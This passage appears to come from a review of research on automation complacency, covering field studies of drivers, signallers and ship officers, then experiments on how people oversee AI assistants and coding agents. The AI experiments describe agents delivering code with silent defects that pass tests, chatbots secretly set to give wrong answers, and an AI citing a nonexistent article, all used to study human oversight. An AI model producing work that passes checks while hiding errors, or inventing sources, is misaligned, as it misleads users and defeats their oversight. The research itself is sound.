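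Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), who had become sceptical over a series of studies, describe in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* an experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did no measurable harm when something failed, although most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. In another study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers picked out 17 cases in which operators had probably lost track of the process, had experts examine them, and concluded that the decline in performance they expected from so much automation was absent.

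Wickens and colleagues objected that the nuclear experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automated assistant itself breaks down or gives bad advice. The crews faced a valve that did not close, while the computer guiding them through the procedure kept working. A good assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve. The objection is strong for anyone interested in complacency, because the crews never had to catch an error by the computer they were relying on.

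They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, for which operators rated the importance of various readings after each scenario. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Because the ratings came at the end, they could also reflect what the crew had worked out by then rather than what it knew when the failure began. The improvement was also borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05).

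The other objections were that the experiment did not measure routine performance and that its eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference. Each crew also dealt with the same general kind of fault four times, so after the first it may have been watching for the next.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. They suspected that any such effect outside the laboratory is trivially small, and they continued to warn designers about the lack of evidence for it in complex work. They have a point, because the laboratory experiments alone cannot show that trained crews will behave like students. But eight crews are too few to establish that the effect is trivial.

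With more automation, the operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying involved in the procedure. These differences were statistically much clearer than the improvement in situation awareness, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given them too little weight. The operators may have sensed a danger that the experiment was too small or too undemanding to reveal. Or they may have made up for feeling less involved by watching more carefully, in which case their discomfort helped them supervise.

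## Field studies and accident reports from cars, railways and ships

The nuclear crews dealt with faults that researchers had planted in a simulator. A driver who switches on her car's automation has chosen to hand over the steering, may have used the system for months, and may never have seen it fail badly. Researchers can film where she looks and what she does with her hands, but they can't plant failures on a public motorway, so they seldom learn whether she would have caught one. Accident investigators know that somebody missed a failure, but often know little about how that person behaved on trips when nothing went wrong.

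### Where drivers look

Most field studies of cars concern partial automation, in which the car controls its own speed and steering while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways. As soon as the drivers switched on Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, they looked down and at the centre console more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Passive fatigue develops too slowly to explain such an immediate change. The drivers seem to have relaxed because they had handed over the steering.

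The same group examined 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* reports that drivers took longer glances away from the road when Autopilot was on. They did not make up for this with longer glances ahead, according to a passage quoted in CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021). But the researchers cautioned that looking away does not always mean inattention, and that nobody knows how much attention a driver using automation must pay to be as safe as in a conventional car. The results support the claim that delegation reduces monitoring, but they do not show that the reduction is excessive.

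Gaspar and Carney, in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, studied ten people who commuted in a Tesla for a week. With the automation on, drivers made longer single glances away from the road, and their longest spells of looking away were also longer. An average can hide these long glances, but they matter because a driver who looks away for six seconds cannot notice a stopped car until they look back.

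The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers, has followed drivers for longer. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a trial in which drivers at first showed signs of disengagement about as often with Volvo's Pilot Assist as when driving by hand. After a month with the system, they were more than twice as likely to show such signs as at the start. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* repeats the comparison with another 29 people. Two of the three groups became more distracted over the month. The third was distracted from the beginning, for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

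Drivers also learn how long they can ignore the car's reminders. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, gave Teslas to 14 people who had never used partial automation. If Autopilot detected no turning force on the steering wheel, it showed a silent message. If the driver still did nothing, it added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders that stayed silent rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers responded faster, but they also spent more time looking away and doing other things.

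These drivers had learned to respond just in time, so an analyst who counted only the escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that they were becoming more attentive. The silent messages are also an imperfect measure, because about half of them appeared when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers also differed a lot, with one accounting for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

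Some cars let the driver adjust the steering within the lane without switching the automation off, which is closer to cooperation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would drive hands-free when most people would feel uneasy. Most of the other owners also believed their cars worked this way, so the belief alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But people who buy different makes of car may differ in other ways, and the survey relied on what owners said they would do.

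### When drivers choose to hand over

At least one field trial found no decline in attention when drivers used automation. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) cites a trial by Russel and colleagues in which 120 people drove partially automated cars for four weeks. They were doing something besides driving 60% of the time, even when driving by hand, and spent no more time looking away when the automation was on. This trial had far more drivers than any of the studies that found a decline.

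Stapel and colleagues had drivers in the Netherlands use their cars without automation for a month, then with automation as they wished for two months. On motorways, the ten drivers with usable data turned their heads from side to side about as much with automated speed and steering as they had in the first month.

This is weak evidence that their attention stayed the same, because a driver can read a phone in her lap without moving her head much. Stapel and colleagues tried to tell from head position whether drivers were looking at the road, but their method classified only 69% of cases correctly, which they considered too inaccurate.

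A more informative finding is that drivers turned their heads more during manual driving once they could use automation than they had in the first month. Stapel and colleagues suggest that they drove manually in situations that required them to look around, such as changing lanes. If so, comparing automated and manual driving in the same month can make it seem that automation makes drivers look around less, even if they have only chosen sensibly when to use it.

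The same problem affects Morando's comparison of the moments before and after drivers switched Autopilot off, because a driver may take over when something ahead needs her attention. Drivers' choice of when to use automation is a less convincing explanation for the results of the first IIHS trial, because those drivers had that choice from the start, yet the difference between automated and manual driving appeared only later.

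Drivers may also hand over control because they are less able or willing to pay attention. In the Dutch study, the share of motorway driving that people did by hand fell from 40% to 27.5% after the first half-hour of a trip, perhaps because they were getting tired. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of drowsy distracted driving while using partial driving automation* describes a project, with data from more than 230 drivers, that aims in part to find out whether people switch automation on when they are becoming drowsy or plan to do something distracting. If they do, delegation could be a useful warning sign of inattention even if it doesn't cause it.

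Crash statistics do not show whether drivers watch too little. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions. The automation may make little difference to safety, or it may prevent some crashes while inattentive drivers cause others.

### Tesla drivers and two kinds of automation

Drivers' accounts suggest that they watch a system less when it seems dependable. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in the first half of 2022. All had Autopilot, which Tesla intended mainly for motorways. Most also had FSD Beta, an unfinished system that could drive in cities but made frequent mistakes. The table gives the number of drivers who mentioned each experience.

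| Experience | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Less mental or physical work than driving by hand | 73 | None |
| More mental or physical work | None | 25 |
| Complacency, such as taking their eyes off the road | 46 | None |
| Driving with no hands on the wheel | 21 | 2 |
| Mind wandering, nodding off or driving while tired | 15 | None |

One driver said he had gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. Another said he looked away for 15 to 20 seconds at a time to answer emails. A car at 110 km/h covers about half a kilometre in that time. He also said he used to read a newspaper on his phone while driving a Honda Civic, so Autopilot did not create his habit. Drivers had less opportunity to look away with FSD Beta. One had taken over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Another estimated his attention at 80% of normal with Autopilot and 200% with FSD Beta.

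Many of these people had used both of the systems they were comparing, so the contrast is unlikely to come from a difference in temperament between the two groups of users. It is reasonable to watch a system more closely if it fails more often. But the driver who went 44 miles without looking up had stopped watching altogether, on a road where he might have had only seconds to avoid a stationary car.

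The two systems differed in more than dependability. Drivers had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months and FSD Beta for eight, which gave them less time to become complacent with the newer system. City streets also demand more attention than motorways, and Tesla had told FSD Beta users by email, "Do not become complacent." One driver admitted nodding off while using "FSD" on long highway drives, but Nordhoff and colleagues counted this as a case of Autopilot use.

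Some interviewed drivers used their freed attention more sensibly. Forty-seven said that Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, for example because they could watch nearby cars instead of making small steering corrections. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) analysed the reasons the same drivers gave for switching the automation off. They often did so because they expected it to fail, which shows that they were supervising it at least some of the time. By contrast, drivers who hung weights on the steering wheel to fool its sensor deliberately defeated a check on their supervision.

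Since 2022, Tesla has dropped the word "Beta" and now sells its system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that other carmakers are developing rivals. Ford plans a new version of its hands-free system, BlueCruise, that will handle merges and interchanges under the driver's supervision.

The finding about FSD Beta may therefore no longer apply. Drivers who have to take over 43 times in 11 miles are constantly reminded to watch the road, but they would get almost no reminders if the car made only one serious mistake a month. As city driving systems improve, their users may behave more like the Autopilot users of 2022, but researchers would need new interviews or recordings to confirm this.

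### Railway signallers who leave the machine alone

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 experienced signallers in four British control centres, usually for 90 minutes each. A system called Automatic Route Setting chose trains' routes from the timetable and decided which late train should go first. The signallers monitored it and could set a route themselves or stop it from acting on a section of track. The system did not show which route it would choose next, so the signallers had to predict this from experience.

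Signallers spent an average of 48% of their time monitoring, with a range of 16% to 73%, and between 1% and 19% intervening. Signallers at the same workstation differed greatly even though they handled nearly identical traffic at the same time of day.

Signallers who intervened less than their colleagues at the same workstation were more likely to say they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also said they trusted it more. Trust did not differ significantly between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little. Signallers who understand the system may intervene less because they know when they can leave it alone.

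But the signallers who intervened less were also more likely to agree that they felt certain the system would cope even if they had no reason to expect it to. That sounds more like blind faith than understanding. The questionnaire also measured how well signallers thought they understood the system and did not test how well they could predict what it would do.

A low rate of intervention is ambiguous. A signaller may leave the system alone because he correctly expects it to choose the right route, because he has already prevented a problem with one early action, or because he has failed to notice a wrong route. Frequent intervention is also ambiguous, since it could come from a careful supervisor or from someone who keeps overriding correct decisions. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know which of the system's decisions needed correcting.

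The rate at which a signaller intervenes may not be a stable trait. Balfe and colleagues watched one signaller twice at the same workstation, with operations reportedly running smoothly both times, and he intervened far more one time than the other. The comparisons between groups are also uncertain, because they involved only 19 signallers and many statistical tests. Balfe and colleagues reported nine significant results, but with 19 questions and three kinds of behaviour, about three of the 57 possible comparisons would be significant by chance alone.

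Posture was not a reliable sign of complacency either. Signallers often sat back while they watched, then sat up and intervened. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the signallers sat back to save effort when they expected little to happen. None left the workstation for as long as three minutes, and they strongly disagreed that the automation worked well during disruption. They seem to have had a good idea of when it would need their help, although the researchers did not test whether they would notice an unexpected error.

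### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket on its way from Bermuda to Boston, with more than 1,500 people aboard. Nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose about an hour after departure.

When the GPS receiver lost its signal, it sounded a brief, quiet alarm and indicated the loss in small letters on its display. It then estimated the ship's position from speed and heading, without accounting for drift from wind and currents. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 30 hours. When the ship grounded, it was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

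The officers still checked the ship's position by plotting it every hour, but they took it from the same GPS receiver, so their checks had almost no chance of revealing the error. A separate radio navigation receiver on the bridge would have shown the error, but they did not compare the two receivers' positions.

The officers also missed or dismissed other signs. The second officer failed to find a buoy he expected but told the captain he had seen it. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with inadequate training, a poorly designed bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

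The officers did not compare the two receivers, but whether they were complacent depends on whether they should have known that they needed to. The second officer's false report is a different kind of failure from watching too little. He had looked for the buoy, not found it, and kept that from the person who could have changed course.

### A test driver who was not watching

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that the operator would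 probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention.

This case fits the definition of complacency much better than the grounding does. The operator had an explicit duty to watch, a camera recorded that she was not watching, and she missed a failure as a result.

Her conduct is weaker evidence about delegation as a warning sign, because she had not chosen to hand over the driving. Uber employed her to supervise a car that drove itself, the kind of monitoring job Bainbridge thought people could not do well for long. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown them using their phones. The NTSB criticised the company for lacking adequate ways to deal with operators' complacency.

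### Hands-free driving and two fatal crashes

Two later crashes involved ordinary drivers who had chosen to use automation. In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Ford using BlueCruise hit stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing two people. WardsAuto reports that neither Ford braked automatically. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes.

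In San Antonio, another driver changed lanes to avoid the Honda shortly before the Ford hit it, according to the NTSB. An attentive driver may therefore have been able to avoid the crash, although the two drivers may not have had the same view or as much time to react.

The Philadelphia crash is harder to interpret. The NTSB determined that the Ford's driver failed to respond because of alcohol impairment. Drunk drivers also hit stationary cars when they aren't using automation, so the failure to respond does not by itself show over-reliance. Still, some people may use automation because they have been drinking, and for them the decision to delegate would be a warning sign. One of the Tesla drivers whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed said that Autopilot came in handy when he had had "a few too many drinks".

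Accident reports cannot show how common such behaviour is, because investigators look only at trips that ended badly. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise in five years. Many of those drivers may have paid just as little attention and arrived safely.

A crash involving a car with automation may not involve over-reliance. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman. According to *Preliminary NTSB findings* (McClenagan, 2026), the driver had overridden the self-driving mode. If that finding holds, the driver was not relying on the automation to drive when the car crashed.

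### Does complacency explain anything?

Some safety researchers think investigators should avoid the word "complacency". Sidney Dekker and David Woods in 2002, and Dekker and Erik Hollnagel in 2004, objected that complacency and similar concepts are folk models, which only replace one label with another. Saying that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers missed the error because they were complacent is circular if the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed it.

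Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that folk models are hard to disprove and easy to stretch to cover new situations. If the ship's officers had failed to plot their position, an investigator could have called them complacent. They did plot it, but the investigator could still call them complacent for not using the second receiver. The word could also cover the second officer's false report, the Uber operator's phone use and a drunk driver's failure to brake, although each would have to be prevented differently.

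Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, mainly defending the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from task performance. Such measurements let researchers make predictions that can be proved wrong.

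Complacency can be defended in a similar way when researchers measure monitoring against a standard, as Bagheri and Jamieson did. Their results made them doubt that their participants were complacent, and they would have had no reason to doubt it if the concept could not be disproved.

Accident investigators rarely have such measurements. The Tempe crash was an exception, because the camera showed where the operator was looking and her job set a clear standard. Calling her complacent accurately describes what she did but does not explain why.

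Blaming complacency for the *Royal Majesty* accident could have led to the wrong remedy. If the cruise line had told its officers to plot their position every half-hour instead of every hour, they would still have copied the wrong position from the GPS receiver.

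## Experiments with AI assistants and agents

People who hand work to an AI agent can make the same mistake as the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who relied on checks that could not reveal the error. The agent delivers finished work, often with tests that the work has passed, and the user has to judge whether those tests would have exposed a problem. Researchers can study how users check the work by planting an error in it and recording what users do and whether they find the error.

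### Checks that could not find the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. They said they checked its output less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the AI had done well before. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards, including one who resumed checking after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Users also described long exchanges in which they kept replying without thinking about the content, with messages like "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

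The researchers then gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each. Participants had to use a coding agent, which wrote its code directly into their file. Before handing in a task, they had to run automatic tests whose contents they couldn't see. On two tasks, the agent's code was correct. On two others, it was wrong and failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the last two, it had a silent defect but passed the tests. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functionality.

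In one task, the code had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The silent defect made it ignore refunds. Running the supplied example again or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They had rarely skipped checking altogether.

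| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in some other way | 2 |

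In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant had done something beyond the compulsory tests, so an employer who counted checks would have seen little wrong in most cases.

Some participants had delegated the checking as well as the programming. One told the agent to handle unusual cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. Tests written by the agent can work if the user understands what they cover. Otherwise, the agent may overlook the same requirement in both the code and the tests.

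Complacency plausibly describes the first two rows, which make up 29 of the 43 failures. Half of the agent's programs that passed the compulsory tests were wrong, so further checks would have been well worth the time if the code had mattered. But the participants did not know the error rate at the start, and one said afterwards that the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. In the other 14 failures, people seem to have lacked skill more than vigilance, since they tried to check the code but chose the wrong test, misread the result or could not repair the code.

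Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The particular defect mattered even more than skill. Nine of the 12 people who faced the refund defect fixed it, but only one of 12 noticed that a timetable program was merging classes that ran back to back. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and is weak evidence of how often programmers catch errors at work.

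### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a user thinks she has evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what she observably does to check it, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether she finds and fixes the defect. The table above shows how much behavioural and effective oversight can differ.

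Participants were only slightly more confident that the code met every requirement when they had fixed the defect than when they had not. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones. A user's ratings may therefore help identify which of her own tasks she checked least, but they would be a bad way to compare her with a colleague.

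Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of this gap is probably time spent repairing the code, so it overstates the difference in time spent checking. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the tasks where they succeeded from those where they failed.

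People who said they often used agents fixed silent defects about as well as people who used them less. This comparison is the experiment's closest test of whether heavy delegators are poor supervisors. The evidence is weak because it relies on 36 people's reports of their own habits, and a moderate difference in either direction could go undetected in a group that small.

The experiment also cannot show that delegation caused the failures, because every participant had to use the agent and programmers overlook mistakes in code they write themselves too. Measuring the effect of delegation would have required a second group that wrote the same functions by hand.

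### After a failure that everyone can see

The user who had caught the AI inventing an article said that it "snapped me out of it". If visible failures generally have this effect, people should catch more of the silent defects that come later. At first sight, visible failures made little difference, since participants caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a set of three tasks and 40% of those that came after it.

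Timing seemed to matter, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that failure makes people more careful but that a single success can undo the effect.

This result would be important if it held up, but the second figure comes from only six people and is suspiciously low. If the effect of the failure had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the rate before people saw a failure. A drop to 9% would mean that the correct task left people less careful than they were at the start. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation, although the difference, which the researchers describe as suggestive, remained statistically significant after they adjusted for task difficulty.

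Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. They made extra checks just as often in both halves, in just over 90% of cases, but recognised the defect more often in the second. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about "made me think there might be a trap". Practice could also explain the improvement, since every participant received the feedback and had already done three tasks by then.

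### What people say they would hand over

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) asked people whether they would choose to delegate to an AI system. The 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, each watched seven videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events, such as what someone did after holding a blanket. They then saw an answer they believed came from an AI system, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said how they would handle a similar task in future.

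Participants chose to use the AI and verify its output in 230 of 392 responses (58.7%), to reject its help in 114 (29.1%), and to delegate fully in 48 (12.2%). When a participant's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times greater. Participants rated their trust immediately before choosing, which may have encouraged them to make the two answers agree.

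Even so, at the highest trust rating, participants chose to verify more often (37 times) than to delegate fully (27 times). This supports treating trust and reliance as separate.

Participants also became more willing to delegate over the course of the tasks. The odds of choosing a higher level rose by about 22% with each task, which would make them 3.3 times as high by the seventh task as at the first. Their trust did not rise correspondingly. This looks like the beginning of a drift towards delegation for no new reason, but fatigue or growing familiarity with the task could also explain it. Nearly half of the participants saw only correct answers, so some of them may have been responding sensibly to a good record, although seven answers is a short record. The 22% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 45% per task.

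The study measured intended delegation. Participants said what they would hand over to an AI, but none of them gave it any work. They could promise to verify its output without spending time on it, whereas a user with a 40-minute video and a deadline has to find the time to check. The 58.7% figure therefore does not show that people usually check.

Chiatti and colleagues recognise this and propose that researchers record enacted delegation, meaning what people hand over during a task. The record would cover scope (which parts the AI does), oversight (what the user inspects or corrects) and recovery (whether she takes back control after a problem). They argue that somebody who delegates a lot and steps in promptly may supervise better than somebody who delegates a little and never looks. The proposal is still untested, but such a record might distinguish Anna, who checks the machine's turn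 before she gives her next instruction, from Ben, who has forgotten about it.

### Handing over an answer unseen

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a quiz tournament in which delegating to AI had consequences. Nine teams of experienced quiz players competed alongside AI agents. On some questions, any human or AI player could buzz in while the moderator was still reading. A wrong answer could lose the team five points and barred all its members from trying again. The humans could not see an AI's answer before the AI buzzed, but they could mute it for the rest of the game.

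In one game, an AI heard a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and buzzed in with "Willy Wonka", reporting 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

Leaving an AI unmuted is a very pure form of delegation, because the team has no chance to check its answer. The team can supervise the AI only by deciding whether to let it play. The teams did this fairly well. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout, and that these teams captured 79% of the gain possible with advance knowledge of what each AI would do. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. However, teams made 73% of their muting decisions later than the ideal moment.

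Unlike most people who delegate to AI, these players found out within seconds whether each answer was right. The result suggests that people can sensibly adjust how much they delegate when they get such feedback, but it isn't evidence that they will do so when nothing alerts them to failures.

### Following an answer that is wrong

Other questions in the tournament tested how the same teams used advice they could see. The players first agreed on their own answer, then saw two AIs' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. In the published version, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and that AIs misled them in 1.5% of cases.

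The second figure may understate over-reliance, because it counts only cases where the team gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. About half the time, the players had no answer or were not confident in theirs. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was right in only 73.4% of these cases. This was sensible in the game, because wrong answers to these questions carried no penalty. In medicine or law, where a wrong answer can be much worse than none, the same habit would be dangerous.

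When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to a correct suggestion 60.7% of the time. Teams seem to have treated the AI's agreement as confirmation, although both could have been making the same mistake.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool strategically and keeps thinking. They ran three experiments with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

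Participants could consult a chatbot beside each question. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. The first experiment had 359 participants, about a third of whom had no chatbot.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

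People with a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer without help. A better measure is the comparison with the group that had no chatbot, which shows that a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people consulted it, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points, which is still large.

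It is less certain that these people surrendered. Shaw and Nave count following a wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. But someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would also follow the wrong answer, and so be counted as surrendering. In the terms used for the programmers, the experiments measure effective oversight, and behavioural oversight has to be inferred.

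The third experiment offers some evidence that people missed errors partly because they made too little effort. When they earned money for correct answers and learned at once whether each answer was right, they rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% otherwise, so many of them could evidently have caught more errors than they did. Because the money and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

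Consulting the chatbot predicted missed errors. In the second experiment, of 485 participants, people who opened the chatbot on a question had about a quarter of the odds of answering correctly when it was wrong, and three times the odds when it was right, compared with people who didn't open it.

It is less clear whether these people relied on the chatbot too much. Among participants with no time limit, those who used it at least twice answered 80.0% of questions correctly when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so they averaged about 50%, almost the same as the 51.5% scored by people who used it once or never. Frequent users missed far more of the chatbot's errors but also gained far more from its correct answers, so they would probably have scored higher than the others with a more accurate chatbot.

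People became more confident when they had a chatbot, which is a stronger sign of poor judgement. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

### Better advice and less effort

Some years before these experiments, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less hard when their AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, he hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview based on mathematical ability. He had the applicants' real test scores, so he could tell which decisions were right. He gave some recruiters an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others one that was right about 75% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. He gave other recruiters an almost perfect AI or none.

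Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% AI spent no more time than recruiters without AI. Recruiters followed the 85% AI about 74% of the time and the 75% AI about 53% of the time. This matches how a careful worker would behave according to the calculation of when to check.

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions because they had become less attentive, but the evidence for this is thin. Recruiters made the right decision about 74% of the time with the better AI and 75% with the worse one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The difference was borderline significant only on a scale that also factored in how confident they were.

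The economist Jason Collins (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration*. He pointed out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done much better if they had always followed it. On that view, they overruled it too often, or on the wrong applicants, and more delegation would have helped. He also noted that Dell'Acqua had described the better AI as performing "very well" and the other "well", so the wording could have changed the recruiters' behaviour as much as the accuracy did.

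The experiment therefore supports the claim that people put in less effort when they think the machine is good, but it does not show that they put in too little. If a recruiter's own judgement is right 72% of the time and the AI's 85%, extra effort is worthwhile only if it helps the recruiter recognise when the AI is wrong.

### Whether delegation predicted missed errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for behaviour associated with missed errors. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured how many remained in each person's final work.

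People who let more errors through tended to skip reading the task at the start, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot, while those who let fewer through read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. Some in the first group doubted an answer, but they asked the chatbot about it and then accepted what it had told them.

In these results, the people who handed over work also tended to miss errors, but this link is partly automatic, because anyone who pastes a passage without reading it also pastes its errors. The researchers had also set the time limits so that people would need the chatbot's help, which left less time for checking.

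The studies differ greatly in what they can reveal about delegation.

| Study | Measure of delegation | Measure of checking | Did delegation predict missed errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Everyone had to delegate; participants reported their past use of agents | Logs of tests, questions and edits | Past use did not |
| Chiatti and colleagues | Choice for an imagined future task | Stated intention to verify | Not tested |
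| Gor and colleagues | Leaving an AI free to answer or muting it | Use of visible advice by the same teams | No test reported |
| Shaw and Nave | Opening the chatbot | Inferred from the answers | Yes, when the chatbot was wrong |
| Dell’Acqua | Following the AI's recommendation | Time and clicks | No clear answer |
| Liu and colleagues | Copying and other use of the chatbot's answers | Reading and editing | Yes, for some behaviour |

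In the two studies with positive results, the measure of delegation is close to the mistake itself. A chatbot can mislead only the people who open it, so the errors it causes will always be theirs. Employers would learn more from knowing whether, among people who all use an agent, those who delegate the most are the worst at catching its mistakes. Only the programming experiment reports a result on this, and it found no relationship.

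Gor and colleagues have released their quiz data, which could provide another test. A researcher could compare how long each team left a poor AI unmuted with how often it accepted wrong advice. Nine teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the analysis would also have to account for how much each team knew. Some of the strongest teams used the AIs' advice too little, while weaker ones relied on it too much. A team that knows few of the answers has good reason to let an AI play, but is also less able to tell when the AI is wrong.

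## Usage records, interviews and surveys of people who use AI

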